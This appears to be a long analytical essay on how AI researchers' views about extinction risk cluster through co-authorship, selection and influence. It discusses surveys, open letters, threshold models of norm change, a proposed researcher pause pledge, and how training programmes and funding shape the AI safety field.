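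Influence between colleagues can also be mistaken for an effect of their field. Shalizi and Thomas show that when people imitate their neighbours in a network, a trait can predict their choices even if it has no effect on those choices. Vision researchers might be relatively sceptical about AI risk only because a few respected ones were sceptical ten years ago and their view spread among people who mostly write with each other. A survey would then find a difference between subfields, and readers would wrongly look for its cause in the nature of vision research.

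### Designs that can separate the causes

Repeated surveys can at least measure how alike people were before they worked together. Suppose random pairs of researchers agree about extinction-level risk 50% of the time, while pairs who are about to meet and write together agree 60% of the time, rising to 70% three years later. Influence between coauthors can't explain the initial 10-point difference, because they hadn't met yet. It could explain the later 10-point rise, but so could an unrecorded trait or a shared event.

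A comparison group would help separate influence from like-mindedness. Shalizi and Thomas describe how Elwert and Christakis looked for people who resemble someone as closely as that person's real contacts do but can't have influenced them. If a researcher's co-authors predict her views better than such people do, the difference is probably due to influence. People who will write with her in three years but haven't met her yet would be reasonable candidates for the comparison group.

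Job moves help separate influence from selection because a person's colleagues change within weeks, while their schooling and temperament stay the same. If researchers who join a frontier laboratory become more worried only after they arrive, selection on earlier views can't fully explain why colleagues agree. Still, some people move because their views have started to change, and a new job brings new information as well as new colleagues. Unplanned moves, such as those after a laboratory closes, are better evidence.

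Random assignment removes selection. Eesley and Wang, in *Social Influence in Career Choice*, studied an entrepreneurship class that randomly assigned each student a mentor who was or wasn't an entrepreneur. Students mentored by entrepreneurs were more likely to choose entrepreneurial careers, especially if their parents were not entrepreneurs. A training programme in AI safety could do something similar by finding two suitable mentors for each student and choosing one at random. If the students with more worried mentors became more worried, the mentors must have caused it, though perhaps through the projects and people they introduced rather than through their opinions.

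When an experiment isn't possible, statisticians can model the network and the opinions as they change together. Such a model divides the time between two surveys into small steps, and in each step someone starts or ends a collaboration or changes their mind. It estimates how strongly people prefer co-authors who agree with them, and how strongly they move towards their co-authors' views. Shalizi and Thomas consider models of this general kind the most successful attempts to handle both processes. But the models require strong assumptions about the mathematical form of each process, and they assume that the recorded characteristics capture every relevant trait. Without data on philosophical taste, a model could easily find influence in the made-up case above.

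### What experiments on scientists have found

The clearest evidence of influence comes from peer review. In one experiment, 247 faculty members at seven US medical schools reviewed research proposals and saw made-up scores that appeared to come from other reviewers. They changed their own scores 47% of the time.

Machine learning researchers seem harder to sway, at least by whoever speaks first. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment on 1,544 ICML 2020 submissions that had divided their reviewers. For about half the papers, chosen at random, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion, and for the rest they asked the most negative. Not everyone complied, but the reviewers who opened the discussion had given the paper an average score of 4.03 out of 6 in the first group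 and 2.76 in the second. The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second. This difference could be due to chance, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if first speakers swayed the rest.

The spread of reviewers' scores for each paper shrank by about a fifth. The reviewers may have influenced each other, but they could also all read the authors' reply to their criticisms, and that alone might have brought their scores closer together. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it randomised only who spoke first.

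Discussion can also increase agreement within groups without bringing them closer to other groups. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between reviewers from different pairs. If research teams behave the same way, conversations about AI risk could produce clusters of opinion even if people chose their colleagues at random.

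Co-authors sometimes disagree, though, even about their own papers. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports how authors at NeurIPS 2021 ranked their own submissions by scientific contribution. When two people had co-authored the same two papers and each ranked one above the other, they disagreed about which was better 32% of the time. Random rankings would have produced 50%. They had probably discussed these papers for months and still disagreed, so it would be unwise to assume that co-authors agree about the risk of extinction from AI.

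A score for a stranger's proposal is also much easier to change than an opinion that someone has defended for years. In the existential risk tournament, participants on both sides hardly changed their views after months of paid argument. The peer-review experiments therefore show that scientists influence each other, but not how much they would do so on AI risk.

Influence over a whole career is harder to study, because scientists choose their supervisors. In *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, a study of how academics become entrepreneurs, Azoulay, Liu and Stuart (2017) point out that people often choose each other for only the few qualities that matter most to the relationship. Similarly, a student might choose a supervisor for her expertise in robotics without knowing what she thinks about the risk of extinction from AI. If the student later comes to share her view,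 selection is a less likely explanation than it would be in AI safety, where the supervisor's view may be the reason the student applied.

### Can signatures replace survey answers?

Public statements identify people by name, so an analyst could easily add signatures to a co-authorship network, but people sign for many reasons. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the early signatories and heard back from 37. Almost none of those who replied had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but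 signed anyway.

All 37 signatories who replied thought that AI was developing too fast. They chose to reply, so other signatories may have agreed with more of the letter. But even these few replies show that people who signed did not necessarily think the risk of extinction was high.

People with directly opposed views on AI signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared in November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the dangers, and of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, led the effort. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories within a week. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), they include safety researchers, ethicists, open-source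 advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible.

One signatory is Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute objects to the speed of the race to self-improving AI and presented the statement as a condemnation of that race. Another is Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement and objects to rules that might slow the race down. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, reports that Verdon worries that Anthropic will use regulation to impose safety requirements on everyone else.

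The signatures record a shared attitude to Anthropic. Treating them as a sign of worry about AI risk would mean counting Verdon as agreeing with Roman Yampolskiy, who also signed and who considers an existential catastrophe almost certain. It would also mean counting Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take the ESPAI survey because of its framing, as agreeing with Nate Soares, who argued the case for extinction-level risk at Harvard.

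A missing signature is just as ambiguous. Dellinger reports that Nathan Lambert, who advocates open models, agreed with part of the criticism but found the statement too strong to sign. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says that many safety groups agreed in private but feared for their relationships or future funding. As the organiser, Hendrycks has an interest in claiming silent supporters, but the pressure he describes is plausible. Hundreds of Anthropic's own staff had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, but Anthropic's staff had an even stronger reason not to sign this statement. An analyst who used only the November list could mistake some of the most worried people in the field for unconcerned.

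### Can posts and papers?

Unlike a list of names, posts on social media give reasons. Lambert and Verdon both explained their positions on Twitter, so readers can tell their views apart. But people who post about AI risk are probably not typical of researchers, and they are writing for an audience. No study seems to have tested whether researchers' posts match what they would say in a confidential survey.

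Papers cover many more people. Roytburg and Miller used a language model to sort papers by topic, and a similar model could search for statements about danger instead. But several authors share one text, so a sentence about extinction in the introduction might reflect what all of them believe, what one of them insisted on, or what they thought reviewers would like.

Mistakes by the model could make co-authors look either less alike or more alike than they are. Suppose co-authors really agree 70% of the time, and the model labels each person correctly 80% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will give both members of a pair a correct label, or both a wrong one, 68% of the time. The measured agreement would be

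0.70 × 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.32 = 57%

and most of the excess over 50% would disappear. But if the model reads joint papers, the measured agreement could approach 100%, because shared papers distort labels for belief just as they distort labels for topic. An analyst would again have to rely on each person's separate papers, and could check the labels against survey answers from a few hundred authors.

### A study that nobody has done

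No published study appears to link researchers' attitudes to AI risk with their positions in a co-authorship network. The NeurIPS survey by Rastogi and colleagues suggests how to do such a study. They questioned authors through the paper submission platform, so they already knew who had written with whom and didn't have to ask anyone to name colleagues.

A tie is usable only if both people answer. The survey received estimates of the chance of acceptance for 26.7% of all author-paper pairs. If the same share of authors independently answered a survey about AI risk, both people would answer for about 7% of ties. NeurIPS 2021 had 9,034 submissions with about four authors each, or very roughly 55,000 ties, so nearly 4,000 would be usable. At ESPAI's response rate of 15%, about 1,200 would be. The standard error of the share of ties that join people who agree would then be about 1.4 points, or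 somewhat more because many people have several ties, which is still precise enough to detect agreement five points above chance.

The survey could include ESPAI's extinction question and questions on present harms, research priorities and the pace of development, since co-authors might agree about one and not another. Comparing co-authors with pairs of researchers from the same subfield, employer and region who had never written together would show whether co-authors agree more than otherwise similar pairs. Repeating the survey every year would show who agreed before they collaborated and how people's views changed, if at all, when they changed jobs. The sample could be biased, because a worried researcher might urge worried colleagues to take part.

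A conference workshop could include a small experiment on influence. The organisers would randomly assign volunteers to discussion tables and ask for their estimates of AI risk before the discussion, straight after it and six months later. If people moved towards their table's initial average and were still closer to it after six months, selection could not be the reason.

Privacy would be harder to protect than in an ordinary survey. Removing names from a co-authorship network doesn't make it anonymous, because papers are public and readers could easily identify someone from how many co-authors they have and which of those have written together. Publishing averages for small groups is also risky, because two members of a team of three could compare answers and work out the third. Readers might even use co-authors' views to guess those of people who declined to answer.

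Rastogi and colleagues promised authors that co-authors and reviewers would never see their answers, and published only combined results, leaving out very small gender groups. But the conference's organisers received the responses for analysis after the review process ended. That may be acceptable for opinions about papers, but many researchers would be more guarded about AI risk. Many employees stayed anonymous on *Pacing the Frontier*, even though their own executives had signed it.

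A university with no say over anyone's papers or job could hold the answers instead. A separate organisation could keep the list linking answers to names and destroy it after the last round. Other researchers could send in their analyses and receive results for large groups only. They could then check the findings, but not download the network and explore it themselves.

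## What do uneven views mean for changing the field's norms?

A field's norms can change independently of most members' opinions. A norm is behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to approve of those who do. A researcher may privately think that dangerous models should not be published but still publish her own, because her rivals will publish theirs and hiring committees count papers.

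Some of the field's norms are much stronger than others. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey from autumn 2019 that asked researchers which parts of their work they should share. 84% said that researchers must share a general description of their methods every time, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. OpenAI had recently withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for eight months because it feared misuse. That caused controversy, but keeping its methods secret would have broken a much stronger norm.

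### How one person can stop a hundred

The sociologist Mark Granovetter used thresholds to explain sudden changes in group behaviour. A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be doing something before that person joins in.

Suppose 100 researchers are deciding whether to refuse a certain kind of work, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must refuse first. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 refuses without waiting for anyone, which leads the person with threshold 1 to refuse, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 have refused.

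If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first researcher refuses and nobody follows. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, so the two groups would look almost identical in a survey. Someone who saw only the outcomes would think that one group was united and the other had a single eccentric.

Enthusiasm doesn't guarantee action either. If all 100 had a threshold of 1, each would join as soon as one other person did, but nobody would start. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) similarly compare a keen group that waits for someone to act first with a far less keen group in which everyone joins in.

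Real groups are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome depend less on small differences in thresholds. In the broken chain above, if one more person refuses on a whim, the number refusing rises to two. The two people with threshold 2 then join, and everyone else follows, even if the person who acted on a whim soon goes back to work.

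Average concern about AI risk is therefore a poor guide to whether researchers will change their behaviour. Change depends more on the researchers who would join in if slightly more of their colleagues did. No survey of the field has measured how much participation researchers would need to see before joining.

### Where a norm would stop

Granovetter's simplest model assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does. Researchers mostly see what their colleagues and co-authors do, so a practice can become normal in one part of the field and still seem odd in another.

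Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network gives an idea of the size of this effect. About 55% of its single-topic authors work on safety and 45% on ethics. On average, 73.5% of a safety researcher's ties are with other safety researchers, compared with 31.8% of an ethics researcher's. Suppose 40% of these authors have already adopted a practice, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, and the others adopt it once half of their co-authors have.

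If the early adopters are spread evenly, everyone sees about 40% of their co-authors using the practice, and it spreads no further. If the early adopters are all safety researchers, 73% of safety researchers use the practice from the start. A safety researcher has 73.5% of their co-authors in safety, so the remaining safety researchers see about 53% of their co-authors using it (0.735 × 73%) and join. Ethics researchers still see only 32%, so the practice doesn't spread to them.

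Clustering therefore helps a norm start but then prevents it from spreading. The calculation leaves out the authors who work on both topics, about half of the network, who might carry the practice from one group to the other. It also assumes that everyone has the average mix of co-authors. An ethics researcher who writes mainly with safety researchers would adopt the practice, and her ethics co-authors would then see it more often.

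A small group that refuses to change its behaviour can sometimes change everyone else's. In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues tested this with ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. Members met in pairs and earned money if they both chose the same name for a face in a picture, so each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then planted people who always used a different name. The other members switched to the new name when the planted people made up about a quarter of the group or more, but not when they made up less.

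The experiment is good evidence that a committed minority can overturn a convention, but the threshold of a quarter may not hold in AI research. Although well over a quarter of ESPAI's respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, a probability given in a survey isn't a commitment to behave differently. The people in the experiment also had no reason to prefer one name to another and lost nothing by switching, whereas a researcher who gives up a line of work may lose a promotion or a grant.

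### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

Norms depend on what people expect of each other, so mistaken expectations can sustain a norm. The 2022 survey of NLP researchers by Michael and colleagues is unusual because respondents both said whether they agreed with each statement and guessed how many of their peers would agree.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
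| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The field should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 25% | 47% |
| AI could plausibly transform society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
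| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% |

Respondents' guesses about their peers' views were badly wrong on scaling and other disciplines but, on average, almost exactly right on catastrophe and the importance of AGI. Michael and colleagues call AGI a "known controversy" because researchers disagree about it and know that they do.

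Part of the pattern in the table may come from people guessing near 50% when they don't know. On every statement that more than 70% of respondents accepted, the average guess was at least 14 points too low. But this tendency can't explain all the errors. Half of respondents thought that most research on explainable models was on the wrong track, while the average guess was 36%. The tendency also doesn't explain the accurate guess about catastrophe, which was well below 50%.

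Loud minorities may also lead people to misjudge their peers' views. The ACL's conferences restricted what authors could post publicly while a paper was under review, to keep them anonymous. People argued fiercely about these rules on Twitter, and respondents guessed that 51% of their peers supported such restrictions, when 63% did. Michael and colleagues suspect that critics of the policy drew more attention than their numbers justified.

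An accurate average can also hide large individual errors. Respondents' guesses were typically wrong by around 18 to 21 points, about the width of one of the five bands they could choose from. Those who said they were completely confident were the least accurate. On regulation, 41% of the sample supported it, but 31% of respondents chose the lowest band, guessing that support was between 0% and 20%. The average guess was 35%, so everyone else's guesses must have averaged about 46%. Supporters of regulation who chose the lowest band would have felt much more isolated than they were.

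### Is the field mistaken about its own worry?

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most other members think. In the standard example, described in Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, Prentice and Miller (1993) asked Princeton students how comfortable they and the typical student were with heavy drinking on campus. Students thought their peers were more comfortable than they were themselves. The Behavioral Scientist's *Pluralistic Ignorance* reports that the men's attitudes moved towards this imagined norm over a semester, but the women's didn't.

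The same thing can happen with opinions about public dangers. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports that, in a survey of 3,653 people in 11 countries, respondents underestimated how many others believe that humans are causing climate change.

The same could happen in AI research. In the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, academics said that discussing AI risk could get them ridiculed. If many of them were privately worried but took each other's silence for indifference, each would have a reason to stay silent.

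But the NLP survey doesn't show that language researchers were hiding widespread worry from each other. If they had been, the average guess about catastrophe should have been well below 36%, and it was slightly above. Researchers can also stay silent about AI risk because they have nothing to say about it. The survey is better evidence of pluralistic ignorance about the field's priorities, such as benchmarks and scaling, than about AI risk.

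The comparison assumes that respondents were typical of all active authors, whose views they were guessing, but only about 5% of those authors took part. If worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as others, the true share of worried researchers would be about 22%, not 36%, by the formula used earlier for non-response. The average guess of 37% would then have been much too high.

News coverage could produce an error in that direction. Responsible AI UK contrasts years of headlines about alarmed researchers with the UCL survey of about 4,000 researchers, few of whom named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher who learned her colleagues' views from newspapers might reasonably conclude that most of them were frightened.

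Worried and unworried researchers may also make opposite mistakes about how many of their colleagues are worried. *False consensus* is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own view. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* (2026) distinguishes it from pluralistic ignorance and suggests that groups may see only some of other groups' views and behaviour. If safety researchers think that 60% of the field shares their concern, and vision researchers think that only 15% does, the average guess could be accurate even though both groups are wrong. Clustered co-authorship would make such errors more likely, since people would be generalising from their own part of the network.

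In ESPAI's 2023 round, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task. Only 10% said "a lot", while 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% "not much". These answers could be accurate, rather than a sign of false consensus, even though the forecasts varied widely. Some 10% of any bell-shaped distribution lies more than 1.6 standard deviations from the centre, which may be what respondents meant by "a lot". The question was also only about timing, and someone who thinks their forecast is typical may still feel isolated in their views on danger.

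### From private concern to common knowledge

Even if everyone guessed their colleagues' views correctly, they might not act on them. Ana and Ben may each know that the other is worried, but if neither knows that the other knows, each may still expect to be alone in speaking up. Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Public statements can create common knowledge, but confidential surveys can't unless their results are published.

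The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. According to the preamble, people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement is meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously. The statement is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited researchers, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

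After that, a doctoral student who raised extinction in a seminar could point to famous people who had done so. The statement probably made the subject less socially risky to talk about, though no one has measured that risk before and after. It doesn't appear to have made researchers more worried, since the share of ESPAI respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

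Signing the statement did not require anyone to act differently, so a laboratory's chief executive could sign it and still approve a larger training run. The statement made a shared concern visible, but a norm also needs a behaviour that people can expect of each other.

A statement that asks for more will usually attract fewer signatories, unless its wording leaves room for disagreement. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that *Pacing the Frontier* asked for preparation rather than a pause and avoided stating the full extent of the danger, so people who disagreed about pausing and about the danger could still sign. However, signatures on a statement worded this way create less common knowledge. Everyone learns that their colleagues want the option to slow down, but not when any of them would use it.

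### A pledge that takes effect only if others sign

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted in May 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI safety, proposes a pledge with a threshold. Researchers would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for some number of months, but only if enough of their peers across the frontier laboratories promised the same.

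Suppose 100 researchers would each stop if at least 49 others did. Without a pledge, nobody stops because everyone is waiting for the others. If they are offered a pledge that takes effect only at 50 signatures, all 100 can sign without risking being the only one to stop. But if only 40 researchers were willing to stop on these terms, the pledge would never take effect.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge whose organisers would first survey researchers to find out what terms they would accept. Signatories would give their real names and prove where they worked, but their names would stay secret unless the pledge took effect. Until then, a website would show only how many people had signed at each laboratory, without naming the laboratories. Researchers could keep the pledge by taking leave, walking out, or coming to work and doing only safety research.

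Synthetic biologists set a precedent when they agreed to stop pursuing mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. AI researchers would have to give up much more, since mirror life was a distant prospect, whereas frontier models are their employers' main business. Those who walked out could lose their jobs, and many foreign staff in the United States would then have 60 days to find another employer to sponsor their visa. Researchers in China could also face government scrutiny. The author also admits that no way of verifying a work email address is risk-free.

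Uneven views would make it difficult to choose the trigger for a walkout. Anthropic's staff supplied 47% of the first day's signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, and Meta's supplied 5%. If pledges followed the same pattern and the trigger were 1,000 signatures, about 470 would come from Anthropic and about 50 from Meta. The walkout would mostly slow the company whose staff were most worried, which many of them would consider the worst result. Requiring a minimum share of staff at every laboratory to pledge would avoid this, but would let the least worried staff block the plan.

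A commenter also objected that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The commenter added that some laboratories are only a few months behind the leaders, so a long pause would require their staff to walk out too. The author replied that the companies still need their researchers, but agreed that a walkout may soon no longer make much difference.

The author argues that the pledge would be useful even if it never took effect. Many signatures would show the public how worried researchers are, and a low count would show that the industry can't regulate itself. The second claim is weak, because opponents of regulation would say that a low count proved researchers weren't worried, and worried researchers might come to believe it. A failed pledge could also create common knowledge that nobody is willing to act. The pledge is still only a proposal, and its author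 can't lead it.

### Impact statements and the Maven petition

A conference and a company's staff have each tried to change what researchers do, and both attempts went further than a proposal.

In 2020, NeurIPS for the first time required authors to submit a statement about their work's effects on society. It also sent some papers to ethics advisers and rejected four on ethical grounds. A requirement like this avoids the problem of researchers waiting for enough of their colleagues to act first, because everyone who wants to publish at the conference has to comply at the same time.

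Researchers had seemed fairly receptive to the idea. In Zhang and colleagues' survey a year earlier, 59% agreed that research institutions should discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it, though about two-thirds of these agreed only "somewhat". People who knew more about AI safety, or who gave it higher priority, were more likely to agree. This suggests that resistance would be strongest among researchers who saw little connection between their work and any danger. Someone who proves a theorem about how fast an algorithm converges, for example, may have nothing useful to write about its effects on society.

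The compulsory statement lasted one year. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced it with a checklist on which authors report, among many other things, whether they have discussed possible harms. The conference kept its ethics reviews. The checklist and reviews are weak evidence of a norm, because authors may comply only to get their paper accepted. It would be stronger evidence if authors discussed harms at venues that don't ask them to.

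In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company was helping the US Department of Defense analyse images. They feared that the military would use the work to choose targets. Google decided not to renew the contract. The signers made up fewer than 4% of the parent company's workforce of about 85,000, far below the quarter needed in the naming experiment, but they only had to persuade a few executives who wanted to keep their engineers.

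Zhang and colleagues found that 59% of researchers supported Google's decision and only 9% opposed it. Opposition to military work depended heavily on its purpose. 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for logistics. The three uses drew opposition in much the same order across regions and in both universities and companies, so few divisions within the field would have stood in the way of a norm against weapons work.

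People's thresholds for protest also depend on what they would have to do. Of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid such projects if their own organisation took them on, but only 42% said they would resign or threaten to. That 42% is 31% of all respondents, which would make for a very large protest if they followed through. But respondents risked nothing by saying so in a survey, and the question didn't specify whether anyone else would resign.

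The strongest resistance came from outside the profession. Researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to develop and use AI in the public interest at an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the American public's average was 1.56. The petition changed Google's decision, but the Department of Defense continued Maven with other contractors, whose staff didn't force them to withdraw. After the protest, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, but its executives remained free to reverse that decision, and the company dropped the promise in 2025.

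## What do uneven views mean for building AI safety as a field?

People who want more AI safety research can build up a community of researchers who already fear a catastrophe, or they can pay for safety work within existing subfields, where most researchers have other priorities.

The second approach is easier than uneven views make it look. Many researchers who think a catastrophe is unlikely still want more safety research, and about five in six safety papers at the leading machine learning conferences of 2026 had no visible link to a safety organisation or funder. But very few conference papers deal with the dangers that worry the community most, such as losing control of AI systems.

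### A small field with its own institutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, when hardly any academics worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently, according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people who took the dangers seriously built their own institutions, including nonprofit research groups, training fellowships and online forums such as LessWrong, where some researchers publish their findings first.

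Much of the money for AI safety comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The publication Transformer reports that the best known of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

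*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and the other 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The largest technical teams it listed were at the UK AI Security Institute (50 people), Anthropic (40) and the research group Apart Research (40).

These are rough estimates from organisations' websites, and the technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 40 people and once with 10. More importantly, the count misses people who do safety research at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations. One reader who works on technical safety at a university thought this made the total far too low. The figure is better evidence of the size of the community than of how many people do safety research.

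### Who gets in

MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. MATS tells applicants that the strongest candidates show "clear mission alignment". Applicants ranked the risks from AI on the application form, and MATS scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference ranking.

This score predicted which applicants mentors would prefer. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors put 15.1% of the top-scoring fifth of applicants on their lists of preferred candidates, compared with 3.8% of the bottom fifth. By those figures, the top fifth made up about a third of the people on the lists, and the bottom fifth about a tenth.

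The analysis attributes most of this effect to screening before mentors saw the applications. But the score also predicted mentors' choices among people who had passed the screening for the largest research track. When one applicant on a mentor's list was compared with one who wasn't, the listed applicant had the higher score 61% of the time, compared with 65% among all applicants and the 50% expected by chance.

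This is unusually direct evidence that selection leads people who agree about AI risk to work together. It doesn't show that mentors reject applicants for disagreeing, since applicants who have read more about AI safety may both match the reference ranking more closely and propose better projects.

Hiring can have a similar effect even if nobody asks candidates about their beliefs. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, and they put the most trust in having worked with someone or in a recommendation from a colleague they know. Jobs then go mainly to people who already have ties to the community.

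The shortage also limits how fast the community can grow by training beginners. An experienced vision or language researcher who moved into safety could supervise several beginners. This is a reason to recruit from existing subfields even if the aim is to strengthen the community.

### Do the training programmes work?

MATS reports that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. But people who apply to a safety fellowship usually want a career in safety, and some would have found one without the fellowship. If 60 of every 100 fellows would have worked in safety anyway, the programme added 20 people to the field for every 100 it trained. It added fewer if equally good candidates would otherwise have taken the same jobs.

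MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 responses, which it warns came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The last three could help someone beat other candidates to a job without increasing the amount of safety research.

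AI Safety Camp, a smaller programme, has had a more independent evaluation. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* traced the careers of 101 people from three camps, so its results didn't depend on who chose to answer a survey. It also assessed whether the people who did more safety research afterwards would have succeeded without the camp. That is the right question, but the answer is a judgement because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The evaluation also assumes that more safety research is good.

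No major programme appears to have published a comparison between people it accepted and similar people it turned away. MATS already scores its applicants, so it could compare those just above the cut-off with those just below. Suppose it followed 60 of each and found that 80% of the first group and 60% of the second were working in safety two years later. The standard error of the difference would be about 8 points, so a 20-point gap would be statistically significant but a 10-point gap would not. Several programmes would probably have to pool their results to detect a modest effect. The pooled results would still not show whether the people who entered the field had made AI safer.

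### Shared money, shared forums, shared beliefs

Members of a close community can also come to share the same mistakes. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines the field's "epistemic culture", the shared practices a group uses to produce knowledge and decide what to believe. It covers forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

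They argue that community-building and research reinforce each other. In their example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads about superintelligence, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models. The student reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evenings, and eventually realises that the same community is influencing companies, universities, journalists and governments. At each step, the people who give the student arguments also offer friendship or career opportunities.

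Money helped spread these ideas. Ahmed and colleagues cite the FTX Future Fund, whose grants expanded the community in 2022 before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. The community survived, so it can't have depended entirely on the fund.

The study makes a good case that ideas about AI risk spread through the same channels as money and jobs. Its evidence that funding changes what people believe is weaker, since funders may choose people who already agree with them. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they can't show that safety researchers are more insular than, for example, ethics researchers. And a belief's popularity within a close community doesn't make it false.

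The study drew little response on LessWrong, where one reader complained that they could not find its main point. People in the field defended insularity to Transformer, saying that it saves time. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, compares three months in frontier AI to three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been hiring, said that taking on people he already knew was much easier than vetting strangers.

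Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences. Some said they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy. Others said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, which is close to what Ahmed and colleagues describe.

Separation between research communities causes problems even when everyone acts in good faith. Language researchers have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with academic venues.

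Agreement within a close group is also worth less than it seems. Suppose *n* people assess a claim, their errors are equally large, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. Their average judgement is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people. With 20 reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20 / 10.5, or about two. If the correlation were 0.1, the same 20 reviewers would be worth about seven. Nobody has measured this correlation among safety researchers, but shared training, forums and funders all give reasons to expect it to be above zero.

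### What happens without the best-connected authors?

Collaboration with other fields could bring in people who make different mistakes. Roytburg and Miller argue that the links between safety and ethics research depend on very few authors. To test this, they took their co-authorship network of 4,564 people, removed the authors with the most ties, and recalculated homophily, the share of ties within a group.

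| Authors removed | All ties | Safety researchers' ties | Ethics researchers' ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 73.5% | 68.2% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 74.4% | 75.9% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| 400 | 90.7% | 83.5% | 82.2% |

Removing 200 authors, about 4% of the network, cut the share of ties that cross the divide from 16.9% to 10.3%, raising homophily from 83.1% to 89.7%. Removing another 200 made little further difference.

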